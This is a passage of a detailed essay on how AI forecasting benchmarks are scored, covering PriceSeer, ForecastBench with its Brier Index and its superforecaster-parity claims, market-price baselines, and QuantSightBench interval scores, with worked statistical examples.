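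Any predictable part is small in any case. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast daily share returns with a wide range of methods. They measured out-of-sample R², which is negative when a model's squared errors exceed those of a trivial constant forecast. CatBoost, a conventional method built from decision trees and one of their strongest, scored between −0.25% and −0.03% on US shares and got the direction right about 51% of the time. Chronos, a general-purpose time-series model, scored −47% when it saw only five days of history and −1.4% when it saw 512. (CatBoost's forecasts still ranked shares well enough to earn large returns before trading costs, so a forecaster who merely ties with no change may know something useful.)

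The score that the no-change forecast would have received in PriceSeer can be roughly estimated. If a typical share's daily returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.7%, its returns over h days have a standard deviation of 1.7% × √h. The average size of a normally distributed move is 0.80 standard deviations, so the no-change forecast's average error over three days would be 0.80 × 1.7% × √3, or about 2.35%.

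| | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 2.14% | 2.53% | 4.30% |
| Average of the six models | 2.35% | 2.80% | 4.82% |
| No change, if daily volatility is 1.7% | 2.35% | 3.03% | 4.29% |
| Daily volatility at which no change ties with the best model | 1.55% | 1.42% | 1.70% |

On this estimate, the average model ties with the no-change forecast at three days, beats it at five and loses to it at ten, where even GPT-5 only ties. The comparison favors the "best model" because that model is chosen separately at each horizon, after the results are known. These results depend on the assumed 1.7%. At 1.5%, the no-change forecast would beat every model at three and ten days, and at 2% it would lose to the average model at all three horizons. Liang and colleagues could settle the matter by using the prices they already have to compute how far each share moved.

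### One market, 110 shares

The hit rates look like better evidence. If the 110 forecasts were independent, coin-flip guesses would have an expected hit rate of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.048. Claude's 0.70 at three days would then be more than four standard errors higher, which is very unlikely to be luck.

The forecasts weren't independent, though, because Liang and colleagues used a single starting date and shares tend to rise and fall together. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed that day at 6,728.80 (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 11/7/2025*, 2025). Three trading days later it was 1.8% higher, at 6,850.92 (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 11/12/2025*, 2025). By the fifth day it had lost nearly all of that gain and stood at 6,734.11 (MT Newswires, *S&P 500 Posts Slight Weekly Rise, Led by Health Care, Energy*, 2025). On the eighth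 it closed at 6,642.16, 1.3% below its starting point (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 11/19/2025*, 2025).

A model that usually predicts a rise would look accurate over the first three days and lose that advantage afterwards. Newer language models have this tendency. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models predicted gains on about 70% of tasks, although only 51% of the returns were positive. If 75% of the PriceSeer shares rose in the first three days, a model that predicted a rise for a random 70% of them and a fall for the rest would have a hit rate of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, the same as the average for the six PriceSeer models.

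Liang and colleagues don't report how many shares rose or how often each model predicted a rise, so this explanation is a guess. It fits the pattern across horizons fairly well. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest hit rates at three days, around 0.70, and the lowest at ten days, 0.46.

Because shares tend to move together, the 110 forecasts provide less evidence than 110 independent ones would. If the outcomes of any two forecasts have correlation r, then n forecasts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If the returns of any two shares have a correlation of 0.3, their directions have a correlation of about 0.19. For a model that says "up" every time, the 110 forecasts are then equivalent to about five independent ones. For a model that says "up" 70% of the time, they are equivalent to about 25, because its "up" and "down" calls partly offset each other.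 The standard error in that second case is 0.10, compared with 0.048 for 110 independent forecasts. With a standard error of 0.10, Claude's hit rate of 0.70 is two standard errors above a coin flip, and it is the highest of the 18 hit rates in the table.

Averaging over the six models adds little independent evidence, because they all forecast the same shares, and the three horizons overlap. The same caution applies to Liang and colleagues' experiment with adding news articles to the price history. Genuine news cut the average three-day error from 2.35% to 2.15% but raised the ten-day error from 4.82% to 5.56%. Fake news raised the ten-day error less, to 5.24%. Real news may mislead models about the following fortnight, but it's hard to tell from only one fortnight of data. PriceSeer's design allows for new starting dates, and a year of them would be far more informative than another thousand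 shares on the same date.

### Uncertainty that a single price cannot show

More starting dates would still not show whether a model could estimate its own uncertainty. The results suggest that such estimates would have been useful, because every model had smaller errors on "consumer defensive" shares, such as food and household goods companies, than on technology shares. For DeepSeek-V3.2 at ten days, the average error was 1.32% on consumer defensive shares and 11.57% on technology shares.

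A forecaster who gave a margin of error of 1% for the food company and 12% for the technology company would have told an investor something important, but the relative error doesn't account for these margins. The hit rate doesn't either, because it reduces each price to "up" or "down", so a predicted rise of 0.1% counts the same as one of 10%.

An evaluator could try to add the uncertainty afterwards by attaching past errors to each new forecast. Walz and colleagues did this for the weather with a seven-year archive, but errors from a single fortnight mostly reflect how the market moved in that fortnight.

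### Which single price the error measure rewards

Liang and colleagues describe a prompt that assigns the role of a financial data analyst, names the share and the date, and supplies the data. They mention no instruction to report the mean, the median or any other summary of the possible prices, but the error measure still favors a particular one.

Gneiting's simulated contest shows how much can depend on this. It included the statistician, who reported each day's true mean, the pessimist, who always said 0.05, and an optimist, who always said 5. Gneiting graded them on four measures. He uses "absolute percentage error" for what Liang and colleagues call relative error, and reserves "relative error" for the version that divides by the forecast.

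| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ outcome | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician's knowledge, best report for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats both rivals only on squared error. The pessimist does best in the next two columns, and the optimist does best in the last. The numbers in the third column are enormous because that measure divides the error by the outcome, and on some days the asset's value was almost zero.

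The last row shows a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows and tailors his report to the measure. He reports 2.366 times the mean when the measure divides by the forecast. When it divides by the outcome, he reports practically zero, which guarantees an error of 100% but no worse.

Two definitions make the remedy precise. Let T be a summary of a distribution, such as its mean, and let S(x, y) be the error measure for a forecast x and an outcome y. The measure S is consistent for T if, for every distribution F under consideration and every possible forecast x,

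E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

where Y has distribution F. In words, a forecaster who is asked for T can't expect to do better by reporting something else. The measure is strictly consistent if every other report does worse. A summary is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent measure exists for it.

The mean is elicitable through squared error, among other measures. Any measure of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), with φ strictly convex, is strictly consistent for the mean when the expectations exist, and φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Asking for the mean therefore narrows the choice of measure but doesn't determine it.

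Some summaries aren't elicitable, and a simple test identifies many of them. If t is the best report under each of two distributions, it must also be the best report when a coin flip decides which one applies, because its expected error is then the average of its expected errors under the two. An elicitable summary that has the same value for two distributions must therefore have that value for any mixture of them.

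The standard deviation fails this test. A price certain to be $90 and a price certain to be $110 both have a standard deviation of zero, but a price with a 50% chance of each has a standard deviation of $10. An evaluator who asks a model only for its standard deviation therefore can't grade the reply with an error measure that rewards the truth. Quantiles are elicitable, so the evaluator can ask for the ends of an interval instead. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proved that spectral risk measures, the family that includes conditional value-at-risk, aren't elicitable, except for the one that reduces to the mean with its sign reversed.

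### The pull of percentage error towards low forecasts

PriceSeer scores forecasts by percentage error, which is consistent for an unusual summary of the forecaster's probability distribution. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100% of the outcome, provided it isn't negative, while one that is too high can be off by 200% or 1,000%. The measure therefore favors erring on the low side.

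The exact size of the effect follows from writing out the expected error. If f is the density of the price, it is

∫ |x − y| f(y)/y dy

This is an expected absolute error that weights each outcome y by an extra factor of 1/y. The best report is therefore a median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, which gives more weight to low prices than f does.

Share prices are often modeled as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. If that curve has mean m and variance v, the median price is exp(m). West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, shows that the extra weight moves the center of the curve from m to m − v and leaves its width unchanged, so the best report is exp(m − v). With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, v is 0.25 and the best report is exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78 times the median, or about 22% below it.

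For a share with a median of $100, the expected percentage errors are:

| Report | Price | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $113 | 50.5% |
| Median | $100 | 43.4% |
| Best report | $78 | 38.3% |

Anyone who reports the mean, which is what an investor would probably want for valuing a portfolio, gets the worst score of the three.

The effect hardly matters in PriceSeer because the horizons are short. At a daily volatility of 1.7%, v is about 0.0009 over three days, so the best report for a $100 share is only nine cents below the median, and over ten days it is 29 cents below. The standard deviation would take more than three years to reach 0.5. The measure is therefore reasonable for next week's prices, though it would be a poor way to rank analysts' five-year targets.

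The newer study by Guo and colleagues has a different mismatch. They asked models to predict a share's return and gave no points if the direction was wrong. If the direction was right, the score was 100 × 2 min(|p|, |y|)/(|p| + |y|), where p is the predicted return and y the actual one. A forecast of +3% earns 75 points if the share rises 5%, while a forecast of no change always earns zero.

Guo and colleagues list as a weakness that the models predict much smaller moves than actually occur. For the three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, the median ratio of predicted to actual size was between 0.37 and 0.44. This would not be a weakness under squared or absolute error. When a return is almost unpredictable, its mean and median are close to zero, so the best forecasts under either measure are also close to zero, however large the eventual move.

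The score rewards knowing how much a share usually moves, even without knowing which way. Suppose a return follows a bell curve centered on zero, so that nobody can know its direction. The best report is then a move of about 0.76 standard deviations, up or down, which earns about 33 points on average. In the study's final test period, from March to June 2026, the three leading models scored between 19 and 27 across all 412 candidate tasks. A forecaster who knew each share's usual volatility but nothing about its direction might well have beaten all three. The study's main results are higher, but they cover only tasks on which the evidence available beforehand pointed towards what later happened.

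A check by Guo and colleagues supports this. They trained a small model, then shuffled its forecasts among tasks with the same horizon, which removed nearly all the information about individual shares. The shuffled forecasts still scored 28.3 on the selected tasks, compared with 24.0 for the same model before training.

### Asking for probabilities of market moves

The alternative is to ask models for probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this with 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed each model a share's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in one or more of four ranges. The ranges, divided at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, covered every possible return. There are 14 ways to choose some but not all of the four ranges, which gives 14 questions. Each model answered each question in a separate session, without seeing its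 other answers.

Andrews and Sarkar checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. In one case a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0 and 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. Someone who treats the probabilities as prices can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet, sell a third of a unit of the wide one, and gain 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever the share does. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single distribution could produce them all.

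The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked measures incoherence. It equals the smallest amount by which a model's worst answer must change to make all 14 answers fit one distribution. The average ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores of the 15 models varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

We would expect such a narrow range of scores if little can be known about tomorrow's return beyond its spread. If returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who read all 14 probabilities off that curve would have an expected Brier score of 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. This is a baseline for probabilities, as the no-change forecast is for prices, and the comparison suggests that the models' probabilities weren't remarkably accurate either.

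Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In their data, more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The coherence test needs no outcomes, so it can reveal bad probabilities years before anyone can score them.

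The answers also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. They tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Adding the user remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%" raised its incoherence about tenfold, while putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced it almost to zero. An evaluator who wants a predictive distribution from a language model should probably ask for all of it in one prompt.

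Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, and nobody knows the true probabilities for real shares. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) simulated a market so that the true probabilities would be known. A limit order book is an exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price. In their simulation, every event the rules allowed, such as a new order or a cancellation, was equally likely to come next. They trained language models from scratch on sequences of these events and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones.

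In the first test, a model started from one state of the book and had to reach a given target state without breaking the rules, choosing the event it ranked most likely at every step. The three models succeeded in 95.5% to 99.4% of cases, which looks like near-perfect understanding.

The model's probabilities, however, were inaccurate. In one example, the rules allowed 20 events, each with a true probability of 5%. The model assigned 24.5% and 24.1% to two cancellations at the same price, a combined 48.6% when the true figure was 10%. Its five highest-ranked events received 91% of the probability instead of 25%. These errors don't affect the first test, because the top-ranked event was legal. Counting how often the top-ranked event came next wouldn't reveal them either, since every legal event comes next 5% of the time.

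That example is worse than average. Chen and Glasserman measured error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the model's probability and the true one for any set of events. The distance was 0.67 in the example. It averaged 0.08 and 0.11 for the two models trained on random sequences of events, and 0.46 for the one trained only on shortest routes to the target. The error grew when the models forecast several events ahead, reaching 0.21 at three events even for the best model.

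Chen and Glasserman also built a simple frequency table, which counts how often each event followed each state in the training data. The average distance between the table's probabilities for the next event and the true ones was 0.00. On the first test, which requires steering towards a target, the table succeeded 0.7% of the time.

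## Yes/no questions: ForecastBench

To evaluate forecasts of real events, unlike those in Chen and Glasserman's simulated market, an evaluator has to collect many probabilities and wait for the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets up a continuing test of this kind, comparing language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

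Half of the questions are market questions, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" They come from four platforms where people bet or post forecasts (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in templates from regularly updated data, such as counts of protests, economic statistics, Wikipedia tables and share prices. A new set of questions appears every two weeks, and since nobody knows the answers yet, no model can have memorized them. The overall score averages a forecaster's mean score on market questions and mean score on dataset questions.

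### From a share price to a yes/no question

ForecastBench's 2024 question bank included 509 questions based on share prices and other data from Yahoo! Finance. Whereas PriceSeer asked models to predict a share's price, ForecastBench asks whether the price will have risen by a given date. The outcome is therefore 1 or 0, and a probability forecast can be evaluated with a Brier score. Forecasters answer each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

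The conversion keeps the direction of the move and, unlike PriceSeer's hit rate, the forecaster's confidence in it. It discards the size. If a share costs $100 today, a close at $100.01 and a close at $160 both count as "yes". Forecaster B's distribution for the $100 share, with a mean of $102 and a standard deviation of $8, becomes a single probability of 59.9%, and so do many others:

| Mean | Standard deviation | 80% prediction interval | Chance of a close above $100 |
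|---|---|---|---|
| $100.50 | $2 | $97.94 to $103.06 | 59.9% |
| $102 | $8 | $91.75 to $112.25 | 59.9% |
| $110 | $40 | $58.74 to $161.26 | 59.9% |

An investor would treat these three shares very differently, but the three forecasts get the same score whatever happens.

Setting the threshold at today's price also makes it hard to distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probability from one who always says 50%, because a share is only slightly more likely to rise than to fall over a week. If the true chance of a rise is 55%, the first forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.2475 and the second has 0.25. The scores mostly penalize overconfidence, since someone who says 90% has an expected score of 0.37. A question about whether the share will move by more than 5% in either direction would reward knowledge of its volatility, which is much easier to estimate than the direction of its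 price.

Some templates preserve some information about the size of a change. One of Karger and colleagues' examples asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Asking about several thresholds for the same date would recover something like the second analyst's table, because each threshold adds one point to the cumulative function. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger list the restriction to yes/no questions among the benchmark's limitations. This restriction excludes single values, quantiles and full distributions for continuous quantities.

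Separate yes/no forecasts also don't show how events are related. If one event has a 60% chance and another a 50% chance, the chance of both can be anything from 10% to 50%. The original benchmark tested this by pairing questions and asking models for the probability of each combination of outcomes. Karger and colleagues point out that a stock market record is strongly related to a recession but probably not to a Spanish World Cup win. The models did poorly. The best, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130 on questions that included these pairs. The superforecasters would have scored 0.076 if their separate probabilities were multiplied together, which ignores any connection between the events.

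### Percentage correct and the Brier score

A bare "yes" to "will the share be higher?" is a point forecast, like "$102". If an evaluator treats bare answers as 100% confident, the average Brier score of a forecaster who gives only bare answers is the fraction they get wrong. To match the superforecasters' overall 2024 score of 0.096, that forecaster would have to be right about 90% of the time.

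Let q be the true probability of the more likely answer. Reporting q gives an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), and reporting that answer as certain gives 1 − q. The second score is 1/q times the first, and 1/q lies between 1 and 2. The ratio of a point forecast's expected score to a distribution's had the same limits under the CRPS, because the CRPS of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the Brier score.

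Researchers have also turned probabilities into yes/no answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier papers on language-model forecasters, one from 2022 and two from 2024, that rounded each probability to 0 or 1 and reported accuracy, among other measures. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but not as the main measure for yes/no questions.

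Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, have an example of what rounding hides. A forecaster says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. Two less accurate forecasters make a useful comparison:

| Forecaster | Correct after rounding | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Says 51% or 49%, always on the right side | 100% | 0.24 |
| Gives bare answers, right 85% of the time | 85% | 0.15 |
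| Says 90% or 10%, on the right side 85% of the time | 85% | 0.13 |

The forecaster who is never wrong has by far the worst Brier score, hardly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The score is calculated from the stated probabilities, which, taken at face value, make every question look like a coin flip. It doesn't reflect that someone who had seen this forecaster's record could treat every 51% as a firm "yes" and always be right.

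Rounding is even less informative for rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each one will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives five front-runners, including the eventual winner, 10% each and everyone else 0.5%. After rounding, both forecasters answer "no" to all 100 questions and are 99% correct. Their Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0085, so the better-informed forecaster does get a better Brier score.

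The difference is small, though, and Paleka and colleagues object to that as well. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% events perfectly but knows nothing more about the 50% events has an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the 5% events but scores 0.15 on the 50% events averages 0.099 and ranks higher. An average Brier score therefore mostly measures skill on the uncertain questions.

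### The Brier Index

Few people know whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. In early 2026 ForecastBench adopted a new headline figure that Kučinskas and colleagues had designed to be easier to read:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the Brier Index, perfect foresight scores 100%, saying 50% every time scores 50%, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0%. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%, and the 0.103 of the best language models at the time becomes 67.9%. A forecaster would get an index of 70.6% by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. The index is not the percentage of answers that were right, since a forecaster who always says 51% or 49% and is always on the right side scores 51%.

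Because of the square root, the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was, because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but they withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after two readers objected. For a single question, the index is 1 − |p − y|, the linear score, which rewards false certainty. For two independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best report is still 100% on both. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that by ten questions, the best report is very close to the honest one.

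The square root doesn't change ForecastBench's ranking, because the institute that runs it averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the root. If it computed the index for each question and then averaged the results, it would be ranking forecasters by absolute error.

The change of scale did affect the forecast of when language models would catch up with superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues had extended past progress in a straight line and arrived at March 2027. The same method applied to the Brier Index gave May 2027 (95% interval: April 2026 to May 2028), because progress that is linear on one scale is not linear on the other.

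### Likely parity in July 2026

The models reached parity with superforecasters earlier than either central date, but within the interval. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for recent information. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

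Earlier results had favored the humans:

| Published | Superforecasters | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| Early 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 |

The superforecasters' score changed because the scoring method did. Their forecasts all date from July 2024, when 39 of them took part. The 2024 row shows ordinary Brier scores on a shared set of questions, while the later rows show Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. The adjustment is necessary because the superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds acknowledge in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

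On a market question, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The score stays proper because the forecaster can't influence the subtracted term. On a dataset question, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how well other forecasters did. AI models that answered some older and some newer questions link 2024 to today, so the comparison is an extrapolation through a chain of intermediate models.

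The evidence for parity is a set of p-values. Cassi's was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the tested direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these rules out equal accuracy, but a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved, and those 57 count for half of their overall score.

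The Forecasting Research Institute lists most of these caveats itself. The human forecasts date from 2024, the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and the results may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that constantly improving systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. The objection to the baseline seems right, but the one about working alone is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues describe a group stage in the second half of the nine-day exercise, when participants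 could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

The company also doubts that market questions require as much judgment as the institute suggests. Some of them, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, could just as well be dataset questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, Good Judgment points out that most of its clients need a distribution over several outcomes or a range of values, which yes/no questions don't test.

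The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", but the ForecastBench evidence he cited was still the July post. Results elsewhere are similarly close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professional forecasters ahead of a team of bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

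### Two kinds of price

A share price of $97 is a quantity, not a probability. People in a prediction market trade a different kind of asset, typically a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance has an expected profit of 14 cents from buying the contract at 36 cents. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by people who think the event is less likely push it down. Traders and researchers therefore read a price of 36 cents as a probability of 36%.

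A share might trade at $97 while a contract that pays $1 if the share closes above $100 trades at 40 cents. Only the contract price can go directly into the Brier formula, as a probability of 0.40.

The contract price only approximates a probability, since fees, risk and the wait for payment can all affect what people are willing to pay. The approximation seems to be good on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

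A contract price is also a quantity that people can forecast, and the original ForecastBench partly rewarded forecasting it. Until a market question was resolved, Karger and colleagues scored a forecast by its squared distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so a forecaster's best report during that period was her expectation of the crowd's future forecast. If she thought an event had an 80% chance but expected the crowd to stay at 60%, she would expect a penalty of 0.04 for reporting 80% until the outcome was known.

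### What copying the market would score

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and many models rely heavily on it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the market price and has a language model review any large disagreement.

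Copying the market price is a baseline that takes no skill and is hard to beat on these questions, like the no-change forecast for share prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with this baseline, using more than 400,000 forecasts on resolved market questions. Each entry is one version of a system or a group of people, with at least 50 resolved questions. With so many entries, a few would beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better.

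Dominus describes this as losing to the price that the entrants were shown, but the test was slightly harder because the difficulty adjustment uses the later price from the day the forecasts were due. Where both prices are known, the due-date price has a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier price has 0.084. A simpler comparison with the earlier price supports the same conclusion. Submitting that price unchanged would give a Brier Index of about 70.9% on market questions, and 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better.

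This is consistent with the parity result. The institute asked whether AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters, while Dominus asked whether either group improves on a price that both had already seen. A system could match the superforecasters by making the same small improvement on the price, or by making no improvement if theirs was due to luck.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower. Without the correction for multiple tests, the p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it already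 ranked first on much the same questions.

The adjustment also makes the published index hard to compare between dates. To get a readable number, the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score before taking the square root. As that average rose from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, even though their forecasts were two years old and their margin over the market had not changed.

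The institute's own baseline runs show how much a model's score on market questions can depend on having the market price in the prompt. The institute gave the same models the same questions with and without the price. Without it, their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5%, barely above the 50% for answering "50%" every time. With it, the median was 68.1%, still below the 70.9% they would have scored by repeating the price.

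## Ranges for uncertain quantities: QuantSightBench

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests language models on questions that ask "how many" or "how much". A relief agency, for example, may need to know how many protests to prepare for in Niger, not only whether protests will rise by at least 10%. Qin and Andriushchenko considered yes/no and multiple-choice questions too narrow for fields such as economics and public health, where decisions often depend on the size of a change, and pointed out that models can sometimes answer these questions through shortcuts.

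A point estimate would have captured the size but left out the uncertainty, and Qin and Andriushchenko thought full distributions less practical to collect and grade. They settled on 90% prediction intervals, for which a model only has to give a lower and an upper bound. Some models already answer this way without being told to. Asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave 4.76 million and added a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. (The practical argument isn't very strong, since a normal distribution also takes only two numbers, though it commits the forecaster to a shape.)

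An automated pipeline generated 1,000 questions from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and the rest range from politics to sport. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025, in three settings: with the question alone, with a short background text, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. Models with the tool could search repeatedly before answering. The background news came from January to August 2025.

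### The interval score

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. It is easy to game with worthless forecasts. A model that answered every question with "minus infinity to infinity" would have 100% coverage. If it gave that answer to nine questions in ten and a range that could not contain the true value to the tenth, its coverage would be exactly 90%.

The interval score, which the statistician Winkler proposed in 1972, closes this loophole by charging for width. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

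S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if the interval contains y, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each dollar of width adds 1 point to the score, and each dollar by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20.

With these weights, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Raising the upper bound by $1 adds one penalty point for width and removes 20 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper bound is the forecasters' 95% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound is their 5% quantile.

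For example, the three forecasts for the $100 share can be written as intervals. A's "$102" becomes an interval of zero width, and B's and C's intervals come from their normal distributions. The share closes at $97.

| Forecaster | 90% interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $102 to $102 | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 100 |
| B | $88.84 to $115.16 | 26.3 | 0 | 26.3 |
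| C | $98.71 to $105.29 | 6.6 | 20 × 1.71 = 34.2 | 40.8 |

B's wide interval covers the outcome and scores better than C's narrow one, which misses it. If the share had closed at $98, C would still have missed but would have scored 20.8, better than B. C's interval counts as a miss under coverage in both cases.

The interval score uses only two quantiles of the forecast. A forecaster who thinks the price will almost certainly be near $90 or near $114 can give the same interval as B, who thinks $102 is the most likely price, and the two will get the same score whatever the outcome. The score also depends on how far outside the interval the outcome falls, but the forecaster has no way to say how far that might be.

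Averaging scores across questions with different scales creates another problem. GPT-5.1's range for Montreal is 440,000 people wide. One of the benchmark's other questions asks about the year's silver shortage in millions of ounces, where a range of 100 to 140 is 40 wide. In a plain average, the width of the population range would count 11,000 times as much, although it is the tighter range in relative terms. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore apply the formula to the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome, then average the results into a mean log interval score. The widths become ln(4.96/4.52) = 0.09 for Montreal and ln(140/100) = 0.34 for silver. Missing the interval by a factor of two adds 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 to a question's score, whatever its scale.

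The logarithmic score is still proper because taking logarithms preserves the order of the values, so the 95% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95% quantile. But logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the formula can't score a company's loss. A lower bound of zero, which is sensible for many counts, makes the interval infinitely wide on the logarithmic scale.

### No model reached 90%

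With the search tool, every model's intervals missed far more often than one time in ten. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how much wider the intervals would have to be to miss only one time in ten, assuming the errors are normally distributed around the intervals' midpoints.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
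| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 times |

If the 1,000 questions are independent, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Gemini's shortfall of 10.9 points is then far too large to be explained by chance, but the order of the top few models could easily be due to it.

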